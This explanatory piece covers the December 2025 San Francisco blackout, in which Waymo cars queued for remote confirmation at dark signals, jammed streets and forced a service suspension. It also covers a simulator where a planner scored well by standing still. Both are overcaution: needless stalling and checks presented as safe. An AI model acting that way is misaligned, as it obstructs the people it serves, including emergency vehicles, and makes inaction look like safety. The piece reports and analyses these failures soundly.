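On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo's driverless cars were carrying passengers. The situation was rare, but the right action was clear, and Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as all-way stops. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Some cars nevertheless stopped to request confirmation from Waymo's remote staff before crossing. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the blackout, many cars sent requests at about the same time, and a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road for answers, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

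If cars send 12 requests a minute and staff can answer 10, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes. On an ordinary day with three requests a minute, the same staff would answer almost immediately, and the records would show no sign of a problem.

An open-loop test at a single dark junction would probably have missed the danger too. A human driver would stop and then cross, while the car would stop, send a query and then cross, so the only visible difference would be a short and apparently harmless delay. The danger came from many cars doing this at once and obstructing the traffic around them. Blocked streets can hold up fire engines and ambulances.

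A simulator can also make standing still look safer than it is. Among the planners that *Qwen-Drive-1.0* compares on AlpaSim, DriveWAM had the lowest rate of close encounters that were its own fault, at 5%, but it often stayed where it was or moved only briefly. Its rate was the highest, at 56%, when close encounters caused by other traffic were also counted.

Waymo resumed service the next day. It said it would give its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would revise the confirmation checks to suit the size of its fleet.
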